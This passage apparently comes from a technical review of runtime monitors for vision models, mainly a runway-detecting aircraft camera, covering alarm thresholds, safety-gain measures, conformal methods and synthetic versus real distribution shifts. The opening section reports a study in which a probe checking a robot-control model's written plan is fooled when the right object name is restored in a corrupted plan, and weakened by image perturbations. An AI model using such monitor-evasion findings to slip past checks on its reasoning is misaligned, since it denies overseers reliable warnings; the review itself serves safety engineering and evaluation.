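If a model writes a plan before acting, it seems possible to check that plan without perturbing the input or running the model a second time. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, July 2026) tests such a check on DeepThinkVLA, a vision-language-action model that controls a simulated robot arm. The check scores the plan against the instruction the model received. Half of the score depends on whether both name the same object, and the rest on the direction of movement, the state of the gripper and whether the plan is well formed.

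The probe reached an AUROC of 0.996 when the researchers replaced the object named in the plan with another one. When they put the right object's name back into the corrupted plan, AUROC fell to 0.493, about chance, although the corruption disrupted the robot's task just as much.

The probe also detected failures poorly under some changes to the camera image, without any such trick. For one-step attacks at five strengths, the AUROC was between 0.551 and 0.692. For Gaussian noise it was 0.625 at the lower of two strengths and 0.463 at the higher. The 0.463 is weaker evidence against the probe than it appears, because the robot still completed 92.7 per cent of its tasks under the heavier noise, against 93.0 per cent on clean images, which left few failures to detect. The one-step attack at 8/255 of the brightness range is better evidence, because task success fell to 55.8 per cent and AUROC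 was only 0.551.

Trinh and colleagues explain that the plan and the action depend on the same distorted visual features, so they change together. The average agreement score was 0.867 on clean images, and no visual perturbation changed it by more than 0.022. The driving-model alarm that Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested did better, but it relied on a clean copy of each frame. The robot probe has no clean copy, and neither does a monitor in operation.

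Input probes have a related weakness because the original frame and its compressed copy pass through the same network. If a smear on the lens hides the runway in both, the two outputs can agree even though both are wrong.

### Compute cost at 30 frames per second

A camera running at 30 frames per second leaves 33.3 milliseconds for each frame. Suppose the runway detector needs 10 milliseconds for a forward pass and twice as long for the backward pass that computes the gradient. Both figures are assumptions that a developer should replace with measurements.

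| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1 | 0 | 10 ms |
| SAFE | 1 | 0 | slightly over 10 ms |
| JPEG comparison | 2 | 0 | 20 ms plus compression |
| ODIN | 2 | 1 | 40 ms |
| PRO, K = 3 | 4 | 3 | 100 ms |
| PRO, K = 7 | 8 | 7 | 220 ms |

Only SAFE and the JPEG comparison are fast enough to run on every frame. The detector leaves 23.3 milliseconds free per frame, and PRO with three steps needs 90 milliseconds beyond the detector's own pass, so it can check every fourth frame. With seven steps, the most that Chen and colleagues allowed, it can check every ninth frame, or one every 0.3 seconds. If the monitor then waits for three bad checks before raising an alarm, the alarm takes about 0.9 seconds, during which an aircraft at 70 metres per second flies 63 metres.

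A second processor would let the detector run without interruption but would not shorten a PRO check much, because each step needs the result of the one before, whereas several image transformations can run in parallel. Computing gradients also requires keeping intermediate activations in memory, and some chips built only for running trained networks can't compute gradients.

A monitor that needs less computation is the better choice wherever a direct signal exists. A system can establish that the sun has set or that the aircraft has left the approach cone without perturbing the input. For unfamiliar content, the nearest-neighbour detector beat PRO on the standard CIFAR-10 network using a single forward pass and a search through stored activations. Kantaros and colleagues warn that such storage can be too much for small devices, but the 7,868 runway images that Dario and colleagues trained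 on would need only about 64 megabytes at 2,048 four-byte numbers per image. SAFE is the natural candidate when the main concern is a false box on an unfamiliar object.

PRO is worth the extra computation only if it catches errors on the developer's own network that these monitors miss. The developer can reduce that computation by running a faster monitor on every frame and applying PRO only to frames near the alarm threshold. If 5 per cent of frames qualify, three-step PRO adds an average of 4.5 milliseconds per frame, though each check still takes 90 milliseconds. However, PRO then never checks frames that the faster monitor accepts by a wide margin, which may include those showing a road that looks convincingly like a runway.

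## Setting alarm thresholds and measuring what a monitor is worth

A monitor's score is useful only after someone chooses an alarm threshold, and that choice depends on what the alarm should detect.

### Catching errors or catching unfamiliar images

The runway camera's monitor might have a high AUROC for separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones only because it detects fog. That would not show that it catches wrong bounding boxes, which are the real danger, because the boxes are usually right in light fog.

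Guérin and colleagues argue that OOD detection is a proxy for the real task, which is rejecting exactly the inputs the model gets wrong. To test how good a proxy it could be, they simulated a perfect OOD detector that used the known labels to reject every OOD image and accept every ordinary test image. They paired each of three image datasets with nine OOD sets (three of unfamiliar classes, three corruptions and three adversarial attacks) and used two networks, for a total of 54 scenarios.

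With unfamiliar classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93 per cent of the model's errors. The errors it missed were on ordinary test images, which it accepts by definition. With corruptions and attacks, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many images that the model had labelled correctly.

OOD tests can also favour the wrong monitor. When Guérin and colleagues compared six published monitors, one that draws boxes around training activations caught the largest share of model errors but did not stand out as clearly at catching OOD images.

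Rejecting an unfamiliar frame can be reasonable even when the box happens to be right. If the detector has never seen a grass strip before, nobody has evidence that it will find the next one, and an operator may prefer not to rely on luck. Developers therefore have a reason to keep checks on the operating conditions, but they should still count how many correct outputs those checks reject.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

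Dario and colleagues judge monitors by three shares of all test images:

- safety gain: the model errs and the monitor rejects the image;
- residual hazard: the model errs and the monitor accepts the image;
- availability cost: the model is right and the monitor rejects the image.

Suppose a detector errs on 100 of 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects 60 of those and 90 of the other 900. The safety gain is 6 per cent, the residual hazard 4 per cent and the availability cost 9 per cent. The safety gain and residual hazard always add to the detector's error rate. Dividing the safety gain by the error rate gives the catch rate, here 60 per cent. Dividing the availability cost by the share of correct outputs gives the false rejection rate, here 10 per cent.

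These are simplified versions of measures that Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) defined for whole systems in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. The original measures compare the system's expected safety and mission progress with and without the monitor, so they can give errors different weights. For example, mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit of 30 is worse than mistaking a speed limit of 30 for a limit of 20. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same three measures to a monitor for automated driving.

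A monitor can perform well on individual frames but poorly in the full system. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes when a camera detects a pedestrian in its path, and ran the scene 53 times with image faults such as smoke and sun flare. Measured on individual frames, the monitor caught 76 per cent of detection errors and reduced availability by 6.5 per cent. Without the monitor, 15 per cent of the runs involved a collision. The monitor prevented only half of these collisions and reduced the car's availability by 80 per cent. Each alarm, even a false one, stopped the car for the rest of the 220-frame run. If false alarms had occurred independently on 6.5 per cent of frames, the car would have stopped after about 15 frames on average.

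A false alarm can also be dangerous. In a second test, on emergency drone landings, the monitor caught about 80 per cent of the unsafe zones. But when Guerin and colleagues scored the zone the drone finally chose, the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard, because rejecting a safe zone could leave the drone with no other safe option.

### Monitoring the safety property directly

A monitor could instead try to predict the behaviour of the whole system, if that is what matters. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) proposes this because a learned component may cope with unfamiliar inputs, and the system may tolerate the component's errors.

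Researchers trained a controller for a simulated cart that balances a pole, then changed the strength of gravity and the length and mass of the pole. For many settings, the cart's movements became very unlike those in training, but the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stayed within its track. An OOD alarm would have gone off even though nothing was wrong.

One monitor predicts the system's next few states and calculates a safety margin from them. For a model racing car that must stay more than 0.3 metres from the walls, a predicted closest approach of 0.5 metres gives a margin of 0.2 metres. The monitor raises an alarm when the margin falls below an allowance for prediction error.

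Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor knows the system's state, the map and the obstacles without error. A runway camera supplies part of that information, so its errors would cause errors in the predicted margin. The method could monitor a landing if another source gave the aircraft's position accurately enough. Otherwise, the aircraft still needs a monitor that catches wrong boxes.

### The runway experiment on uncorrupted images

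Dario and colleagues trained YOLOv5-n, a small version of a widely used single-pass object detector, for 20 rounds on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with exactly one runway per image. As before, an image counts as an error if the detector misses the runway, draws an extra box or produces an overlap below 0.7.

By that strict standard, the detector erred on 20.2 per cent of the images. Each image has one runway, so the published recall of 0.781 implies an error rate of at least 21.9 per cent. The two figures probably come from slightly different settings.

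The three monitors ran in series. The approach-cone check and the image-statistics monitor could reject a frame before the detector processed it, and the activation monitor could reject the detector's output. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
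|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – | 20.2 |
| Approach cone | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 | 19.6 |
| Image statistics | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 | 19.9 |
| Activations | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 | 18.1 |
| Cone and activations | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 | 17.7 |

Together, the monitors caught 48 per cent of the errors (9.7 of 20.2 percentage points). Dario and colleagues point out that this nearly equals the sum of the three separate gains (12.7 points) and conclude that the monitors complement each other. But the monitors also rejected 39 per cent of the images that the detector had got right, or 31.1 per cent of all images. Dario and colleagues say that this loss of availability is too large for a safety-critical system.

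The monitors look even weaker when compared with random rejection. If images were rejected at random, 20.2 per cent of those rejected would be errors, because that is the error rate of the whole set. Errors make up 22 per cent of the images rejected by the cone check and 21 per cent of those rejected by the image-statistics monitor. All three monitors together reject 40.8 per cent of images and catch 48 per cent of the errors, while rejecting as many images at random would catch 40.8 per cent. Among the images that the system still uses, the error rate falls only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. The activation monitor accounts for most of that reduction, and adding image statistics to the other two monitors does not improve the result in the last column.

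This comparison is somewhat unfair to the cone check. The check is designed to reject all views outside the approach cone, even those the detector handles correctly, and the test set contains views outside the cone. Some of the reduction in availability therefore results from a rule that the designers chose.

### The runway experiment on corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then applied five corruptions at three severities to all 2,212 images. They did not use the cone check, because corrupting an image does not change the position data. The table gives the percentage catch rates and false rejection rates calculated from their results.

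| Corruption and severity | Detector wrong | Image statistics: errors caught | Image statistics: correct outputs rejected | Activations: errors caught | Activations: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 8 |
| Brightness 1 | 28 | 85 | 80 | 23 | 12 |
| Brightness 2 | 45 | 99 | 98 | 28 | 16 |
| Brightness 3 | 61 | 100 | 100 | 34 | 25 |
| Defocus blur 1 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 22 | 11 |
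| Defocus blur 2 | 42 | 100 | 100 | 22 | 20 |
| Defocus blur 3 | 62 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 40 |
| Fog 1 | 24 | 37 | 41 | 21 | 10 |
| Fog 2 | 26 | 76 | 79 | 22 | 12 |
| Fog 3 | 29 | 96 | 94 | 27 | 13 |
| Frosted-glass blur 1 | 27 | 19 | 20 | 18 | 13 |
| Frosted-glass blur 2 | 39 | 16 | 22 | 16 | 18 |
| Frosted-glass blur 3 | 41 | 70 | 73 | 20 | 18 |
| Gaussian noise 1 | 32 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 17 |
| Gaussian noise 2 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 6 | 37 |
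| Gaussian noise 3 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 6 | 46 |

The image-statistics monitor catches every error under Gaussian noise, but only because it rejects almost every image. Its two rates are close in every row. It can often detect that a set of images is corrupted, but it can't identify which of those images the detector will get wrong.

An OOD score can be very misleading, as in the strongest fog, where the monitor rejects 95 per cent of images, compared with 19 per cent of clear ones. Estimated from this one threshold, the AUROC for separating foggy images from clear ones is about 0.88. For separating the detector's errors from its correct outputs within the fog, the AUROC is 0.51, roughly chance, and the detector is right on 71 per cent of the foggy images. Dario and colleagues consider heavy rejection acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. That may be true of a broken sensor,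 but the crew of an aircraft approaching a foggy airport would lose the use of the camera for nearly the whole landing.

Frosted-glass blur causes the opposite failure. At severity 2, the detector's error rate rises from 20 to 39 per cent, but the monitor rejects 19.4 per cent of images, barely more than the 19.1 per cent it rejects when images are uncorrupted.

A plausible reason, which Dario and colleagues did not test, is that the corruption barely changes the four statistics. The usual frosted-glass procedure swaps pixels with near neighbours and adds a little smoothing. Swapping leaves the collection of pixel values unchanged, so brightness, saturation and entropy should barely move. Swapping also roughens outlines, which may offset the edges that smoothing removes. Defocus blur only removes edges, and at severity 2 the monitor rejects every image. Anyone with the images could test this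 by computing the four statistics before and after the corruption.

At the highest noise strength, the activation monitor catches 6 per cent of errors and rejects 46 per cent of correct outputs, so an alarm from it makes an error less likely. This is probably because heavy noise makes the detector miss the runway altogether. The monitor then has no box to examine and raises no alarm, while the boxes that the detector does draw, many of them correct, trigger alarms because their activations are unusual. It would help to add a simple rule that raises an alarm when the position data place a runway in view but the detector draws no box.

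### When errors are rare

A detector that errs on a fifth of its images would never be deployed. Suppose a better one errs on 1 per cent, and the three monitors perform as they did on uncorrupted images, catching 48 per cent of errors and rejecting 39 per cent of correct outputs. In 10,000 frames, they would catch 48 of the 100 errors and reject 3,861 of the 9,900 correct outputs. Only 48 of the 3,909 alarms, or 1.2 per cent, would flag real errors.

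The general rule is

odds that an alarm is an error = odds of an error × (catch rate / false rejection rate).

The ratio in brackets is 1.23 for the three monitors together, so an alarm barely changes the odds of an error. The activation monitor alone has a ratio of 2.4, so 2.4 per cent of its alarms would correspond to real errors. The three monitors' combined false rejection rate would have to fall to about 0.5 per cent, an eightieth of its current value, for half of their alarms to correspond to real errors at a catch rate of 48 per cent.

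The calculation assumes that the rates carry over to the better detector, but they may not. Its remaining errors could be stranger and easier to catch, or they could be the most ordinary-looking ones. A developer needs to measure both rates again whenever the model changes. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common errors are.

### Calibrating on new sites with an alarm budget

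An obvious way to set a threshold is to choose the value that only the top 1 per cent of scores from ordinary frames exceed. The result depends on where those frames come from. Frames of the same runway are nearly identical, so if some are used to fit the monitor and others to set the threshold, the second group will resemble the fitting data more than frames of a new runway would. For this reason, Dario and colleagues split their training and validation images by runway, with 22 runways in one set and 5 in the other.

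A threshold set from training images can reject more images than expected, as happened with their image-statistics monitor. By the earlier calculation, cut-offs of 1 per cent would reject about 8 per cent of ordinary images, but the monitor rejected 19 per cent of uncorrupted images of new runways. Some of those images lay outside the approach cone, but differences between runways probably account for part of the gap.

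The number of sites limits what calibration can establish. If 5 per cent of runways have an unusual appearance, such as pale concrete in a desert, there is a 77 per cent chance that five calibration runways include none of them. About 60 runways are needed to bring that chance below 5 per cent, however many frames each one supplies.

An alarm budget sets the false-alarm rate that the threshold must meet. At ten frames per second, the camera captures 770 frames during the 77-second flight through the approach cone. If the operator will tolerate one false alarm in 100 approaches, the budget is one in 77,000 frames, or about 0.47 alarms per hour of camera use. A monitor that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of single frames produces 360 false alarms per hour.

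1. Set aside whole runways that played no part in fitting the model or the monitor, and divide them into a calibration group and a checking group.
2. Fix the alarm budget per hour before looking at any results.
3. Replay complete approaches from the calibration group in time order. Count each unbroken run of alarms as one, and raise the threshold until the count is within budget.
4. Freeze the threshold and replay the checking group. Report the worst runway as well as the average.
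5. Measure the safety gain at that threshold. If it is too small, improve the monitor and leave the budget alone.

Step 4 needs a lot of data, because a tester who sees no alarms in T hours can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/T per hour. Confirming the budget above would therefore take 6.4 hours, or about 300 approaches, without a false alarm.

### Accumulating evidence over frames

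A single-frame threshold is unlikely to meet such a budget and still detect many out-of-distribution inputs. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) warn in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that alarms based on one frame are oversensitive, and they combine evidence from many frames.

For each frame, the monitor calculates a p-value, the share of calibration images whose scores are at least as high as the new frame's. A p-value of 0.01 means 1 in 100 calibration images scored at least as high. If the new frames come from the same distribution as the calibration images, the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. If the p-values cluster near 0, the images have changed.

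The power martingale measures that clustering. It starts at 1, and each frame multiplies it by εp^(ε−1), where ε is between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p. A frame with p = 0.25 leaves the product unchanged, p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and p = 1 halves it. If all the frames are familiar, the factor averages 1, and the probability that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent.

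In this made-up run, fog begins at frame 5.

| Frame | p-value | Factor | Product | Product, never below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 0.72 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 3.6 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 9.0 | 31 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 45 | 156 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 113 | 391 |

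With a threshold of 100, the plain product raises the alarm on the fifth foggy frame. No frame in the run would trigger a single-frame alarm set at p < 0.01.

The plain product becomes slow to raise an alarm on long flights. Its factor averages 1 on familiar frames, but the typical factor is below 1, so after 100 clear frames the product is typically about four billionths. It would then take around 20 foggy frames to reach the threshold of 100. In the last column, the product is reset to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so it reaches the threshold on the fourth foggy frame. On a logarithmic scale, this is a cumulative sum, a standard method for detecting a change in a stream of measurements.

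The reset weakens the guarantee against false alarms. With independent p-values, a threshold of h now ensures only that false alarms are at least h frames apart on average. Meeting the budget of one false alarm in 77,000 frames would require a threshold of 77,000. Fog like that in the table would then trigger the alarm in ten frames, or one second, during which the aircraft flies 70 metres.

Real frames aren't independent, so the operating threshold should come from replayed approaches. A harmless but unusual runway might give p = 0.1 on frame after frame. Each frame would then multiply the product by 1.58, and the product would pass 100 after 11 frames. Accumulation averages out noise that varies from frame to frame, but it amplifies any lasting difference between a new site and the calibration sites. It also does little to catch an error that lasts a single frame.

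Cai and Koutsoukos make their monitors depend less on single inputs by generating several images similar to each frame, or by using a sliding window of recent frames. They tested the monitors in a driving simulator, where rain caused an emergency-braking system to misjudge distances, and reported very few false alarms and a delay of less than one second. *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder* (2021) builds on the same test but averages the martingale over all values of ε, so the designer doesn't have to choose one.

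If a frame scores higher than every calibration image, its p-value is 0 and the product becomes infinite. Adding 1 to both the count and the number of calibration images prevents this. With 1,458 calibration images, no single frame can then multiply the product by more than 19.

### Why conformal guarantees fail under the shift

The p-values above come from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn calibration scores into guarantees. If 99 calibration frames and one new frame are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new frame's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 5 per cent chance of being among the five highest, whatever the model or the scores.

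For an OOD alarm, that argument limits false alarms on familiar frames but does not guarantee how many unfamiliar ones the monitor catches. Developers also use conformal prediction to widen a predicted box until it contains the true runway 95 per cent of the time. In fog, which is the kind of shift the monitor should detect, the new frame no longer comes from the same distribution as the calibration frames, so the positions are not equally likely and the 95 per cent guarantee no longer holds. Successive frames of one approach can break exchangeability even in clear weather.

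Robust conformal prediction allows for a limited shift, but the designer has to state the limit in advance. Lin and colleagues found that, in every setting, the shifts in their driving simulations exceeded what the method allowed.

They used adaptive conformal prediction, which makes no assumption about the distribution. It keeps a working error allowance δₜ and updates it after each prediction:

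δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ),

where δ is the target error rate, γ the step size, and eₜ is 1 if the last prediction range missed the truth and 0 if it did not. A miss lowers the allowance, which widens the next range. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches δ whatever happens to the data.

That promise concerns the average, so it can still hold when many misses come in a row. With Lin and colleagues' values, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each successful prediction raises the allowance by 0.0005 and each miss lowers it by 0.0045. After 600 clear frames without a miss, the allowance rises from 0.1 to 0.4. If fog then arrives, the method can miss on 89 frames in a row before the allowance falls below zero and the range becomes unlimited. At ten frames per second, that is almost nine seconds, or 620 metres of flight.

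The update also needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. Lin and colleagues had it because they could observe the car's actual position five steps later. A runway camera in operation has no true bounding box to compare with the predicted one unless another sensor is accurate enough to supply it.

In tests, the adaptive method caught 97 per cent of upcoming violations when a simulated race car met up to five other vehicles instead of one, but only 54 per cent of its alarms were correct. When the model car lost five of its 21 distance readings, the method caught 56 per cent of violations without retraining. Retraining the predictor on saved failures from the new condition raised that to 94 per cent, so the higher figure applies to a system already trained on failures from that fault.

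### Tuning on the corruptions used for the test

A threshold looks better than it is when the developer tunes it on the same kind of corruption used to test it, even if the images differ. In this made-up example, a developer chooses among three thresholds by maximising the average catch rate minus the false rejection rate.

| Threshold | Correct outputs rejected | Noise errors caught | Fog errors caught | Frosted-glass errors caught |
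|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 99% | 90% | 70% |
| Middle | 8% | 97% | 80% | 35% |
| High | 2% | 95% | 55% | 12% |

If the developer tunes on all three corruptions, the low threshold scores best, with 66 points, and the developer reports that the monitor catches 70 per cent of frosted-glass errors. If the developer tunes without frosted glass, the middle threshold scores best, with 80.5 points, and the monitor catches 35 per cent of those errors. The second figure is the better guide to how the monitor will handle an unexpected corruption, because the developer would choose the low threshold, which works better on frosted glass, only after seeing frosted glass.

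Leave-one-family-out testing applies this comparison to every family in turn. The developer removes one family, uses the rest to set the threshold and every other adjustable part of the monitor, and then measures performance on the removed family. The developer should remove related families, such as shot noise and Gaussian noise, together and at every severity.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, ran such a test on image classifiers. They combined three datasets, two networks and four monitors, and treated each of nine threats in turn as the target, including corruptions, adversarial attacks and unfamiliar classes. For each target, they set the threshold in four ways, using ordinary images alone or adding the target threat, the other eight threats, or all nine. Ordinary images plus the target threat gave the best results. Many published evaluations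 in effect tune on the target threat too, because they split one test set into a tuning half and a testing half, so their results may not represent performance against unforeseen threats. Dang and colleagues report rankings and significance tests, which show that the advantage is real but not how large it is.

More surprisingly, the other eight threats were a poor substitute for the target. Without the target, the best threshold came from ordinary images alone. In one example that Dang and colleagues examined, the threats differed so much that they spread out the scores of both errors and correct outputs, which moved the threshold away from a suitable value for the target. With all nine threats, the target was so diluted that including it made no significant difference.

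Their preferred tuning measure is the geometric mean of the catch rate and the share of correct outputs accepted, which weighs the two equally however rare errors are. On the uncorrupted runway images, the three monitors together would score 0.54 and the activation monitor alone 0.43, although the activation monitor's alarms are much more likely to flag real errors. For a landing system, the alarm budget should set the threshold, and the geometric mean is useful at most for comparing monitors.

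Leaving a corruption family out of a test can hide a monitor's weakness even when nobody has tuned anything on corruptions. Dario and colleagues fitted the image-statistics monitor to uncorrupted images only. At severity 2, it catches an average of 94 per cent of errors over brightness, defocus blur, fog and noise, but 16 per cent under frosted-glass blur, so a tester who omitted frosted glass would have reported 94 per cent.

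## How well synthetic perturbations predict real distribution shifts

A leave-one-family-out test measures how well a monitor performs on a type of synthetic corruption that its developer did not tune it on. Real fog differs even more from the corruptions used for tuning, and how well the test results apply to it depends on what the developer wants to conclude from them.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

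Someone who tests a runway camera with synthetic fog may hope to establish any of these:

- models that do better in synthetic fog also do better in real fog;
- the error rate in synthetic fog is close to the error rate in real fog;
- a monitor that raises an alarm in synthetic fog also raises one in real fog.

Suppose three detectors, tested without a runtime monitor, miss the runway in 10, 15 and 20 per cent of synthetic foggy images, and in 30, 45 and 60 per cent of real ones. The correlation between the synthetic and real miss rates is 1, so an aircraft maker could use the synthetic results to choose the detector that misses the fewest runways in real fog. But an assessor who took that detector's 10 per cent at face value would underestimate its real miss rate by a factor of three.

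Most of the research concerns how models rank. Researchers need only a large collection of models and two test sets for this, and they summarise the result as a correlation across models. A developer with a single runway detector usually cares more about how often it will fail and whether the alarm will sound, and a correlation across other people's models does not measure either.

### Effective robustness

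More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so models' scores on two tests can correlate even if the tests have nothing else in common. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) therefore measured robustness separately from accuracy in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test settings, including 38 kinds of corruption, stylised images, PGD attacks and seven natural distribution shifts, where "natural" means that nobody altered the images.

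For a model f, let acc₁(f) be its accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. They first fit a curve β through 78 ordinary models, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from a model's standard accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

The curve is a straight line when both accuracies are plotted on a logit scale, log(a/(1 − a)), which stretches values near 0 and 1. Suppose the line lowers every logit by 0.6. A model with 80 per cent standard accuracy should then reach 68.7 per cent on the shifted images, and one with 90 per cent should reach 83.2. If they actually score 75 and 76 per cent, the first model's effective robustness is +6.3 points and the second's is −7.2, even though the second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images.

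A model can gain effective robustness while losing accuracy on both standard and shifted images, so Taori and colleagues also compare each modified model with its unmodified version. For example, adversarially trained networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on small changes between neighbouring video frames, but those built on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same test.

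For ordinary models, standard accuracy predicted accuracy under distribution shift very well. The fit was almost exact on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected using the original ImageNet procedure. The models' ranking by accuracy on unaltered images would therefore have predicted their ranking on ImageNetV2 without any corruption test.

### No synthetic test worked for every natural shift

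Taori and colleagues asked whether models with effective robustness to synthetic shifts also have it on natural ones. The correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and effective robustness averaged over corruptions was 0.24, and for adversarial attacks it was −0.05.

They repeated the calculation for every synthetic test and every natural shift. The table gives some of the results, with small differences from the figures above in the second decimal place. For "Neighbouring frames", a model is wrong if it misclassifies any of up to 20 similar frames around a chosen video frame. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

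| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Single video frames | Neighbouring frames | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Average of attacks | −0.04 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Motion blur | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
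| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |

No synthetic test correlated highly with all seven natural shifts. This is partly because of ImageNet-A, an unusual test made up of images that one model misclassified. No synthetic test's correlation with it exceeded 0.16. Excluding it helps only a little, since even motion blur, the most consistent synthetic test on the other six shifts, had a minimum correlation of 0.25.

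Robustness to synthetic fog has a strong negative correlation with robustness to the small changes between neighbouring video frames. This is probably because adversarially trained networks handle those changes well but handle fog's loss of contrast badly. A runway camera has to cope with both, so a developer who chose a network by its fog score alone might get one whose bounding box jumps from frame to frame.

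Training on a corruption may not improve robustness to a natural shift, even if the two are correlated. Brightness had one of the highest correlations with ImageNetV2, but a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.28 points there, and one trained on synthetic fog had −0.83. Only training on much larger and more varied image datasets helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always work.

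For a runway camera, the main limitation is that the natural shifts come from new photographs, new backgrounds and video, and none of them isolates weather, darkness or a faulty sensor. A corruption designed to imitate fog could predict accuracy in fog even if it fails to predict accuracy on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

### Choosing corruptions that predict better

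Average robustness to synthetic corruptions may poorly predict robustness to real distribution shifts because the usual sets contain several versions of the same corruption. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, measured how much each pair of 40 corruptions overlaps. Two corruptions overlap if training on one makes a network robust to the other.

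Let G(a→b) be the gain in robustness to corruption b from training on corruption a, where robustness is the share of clean accuracy that survives. For blur and noise, the overlap score is

O = ½ [G(blur→noise) / G(noise→noise) + G(noise→blur) / G(blur→blur)],

with negative results set to zero. Suppose an ordinary network keeps 50 per cent of its accuracy under noise and 60 per cent under blur. Training on noise raises these to 90 and 70, and training on blur raises them to 60 and 90. The score is ½ (10/40 + 10/30), or 0.29. A score of 1 would mean that training on either corruption protects against the other as well as training on it directly.

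Each corruption then has a list of 40 overlap scores. Laugros and colleagues grouped corruptions with similar lists, increasing the number of groups until the lists within a group had an average correlation above 0.5. This gave six categories. Five correspond roughly to spatial changes, blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour, and the sixth is a mixture. As a check, they measured 21 models' robustness to every corruption. The average correlation between the robustness scores for two corruptions was 0.67 within a category and 0.10 across categories.

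To see what makes a good selection of perturbations, the researchers generated 1,000 random benchmarks with each of several selection methods. They measured how well the models' average drop in accuracy on each benchmark correlated with their drop on five natural test sets, which include drawings and artistic renditions as well as photographs.

| Categories | Corruptions from each | Total corruptions | Average correlation |
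|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.720 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.740 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 0.748 |

The balance between corruption categories also matters. Swapping corruptions in a 12-corruption benchmark so that most came from a few categories lowered the average correlation from 0.740 to 0.680, below that of a benchmark with only six corruptions, one from each of the six categories.

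The best recipe gave a modest gain over the existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, the second of which tests sequences of subtly altered images. One of these benchmarks averaged 0.702 and the other 0.650. On ImageNetV2, however, the best recipe scored 0.785, lower than the existing benchmarks' 0.857 and 0.920, and Laugros and colleagues do not know why.

All these figures are far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for ImageNetV2. The two studies used different models, but their different measures probably explain more of the gap. Laugros and colleagues compare losses of accuracy directly, which is fair only if the models are about equally accurate on clean images. They state that their models are, but their set includes both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks, and Taori and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 69.8 and 76.1 per cent for the standard versions. Some of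 the high correlation may therefore come from more accurate models losing less accuracy on every test.

A tester can still use the method to avoid redundant tests. A runway test with Gaussian, shot and impulse noise covers little more than a test with one of them, so a colour shift or a tilt might be a more useful addition. This applies when the goal is to rank models, but *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting models, keeps corruptions that rank models alike because similar scores can come from different failures. Two corruptions may also need different repairs because they enter at different stages of image capture, as when low light and a bad data link both produce noise in a runway image.

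### Street scenes in real fog, snow and darkness

The most direct comparison for weather comes from road scenes. Agnihotri and colleagues took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, whose street photographs show ordinary weather. They tested the models on Cityscapes images altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, and on ACDC, a collection of photographs of similar streets at night and in real fog, rain and snow. They scored the models by mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions match the true ones.

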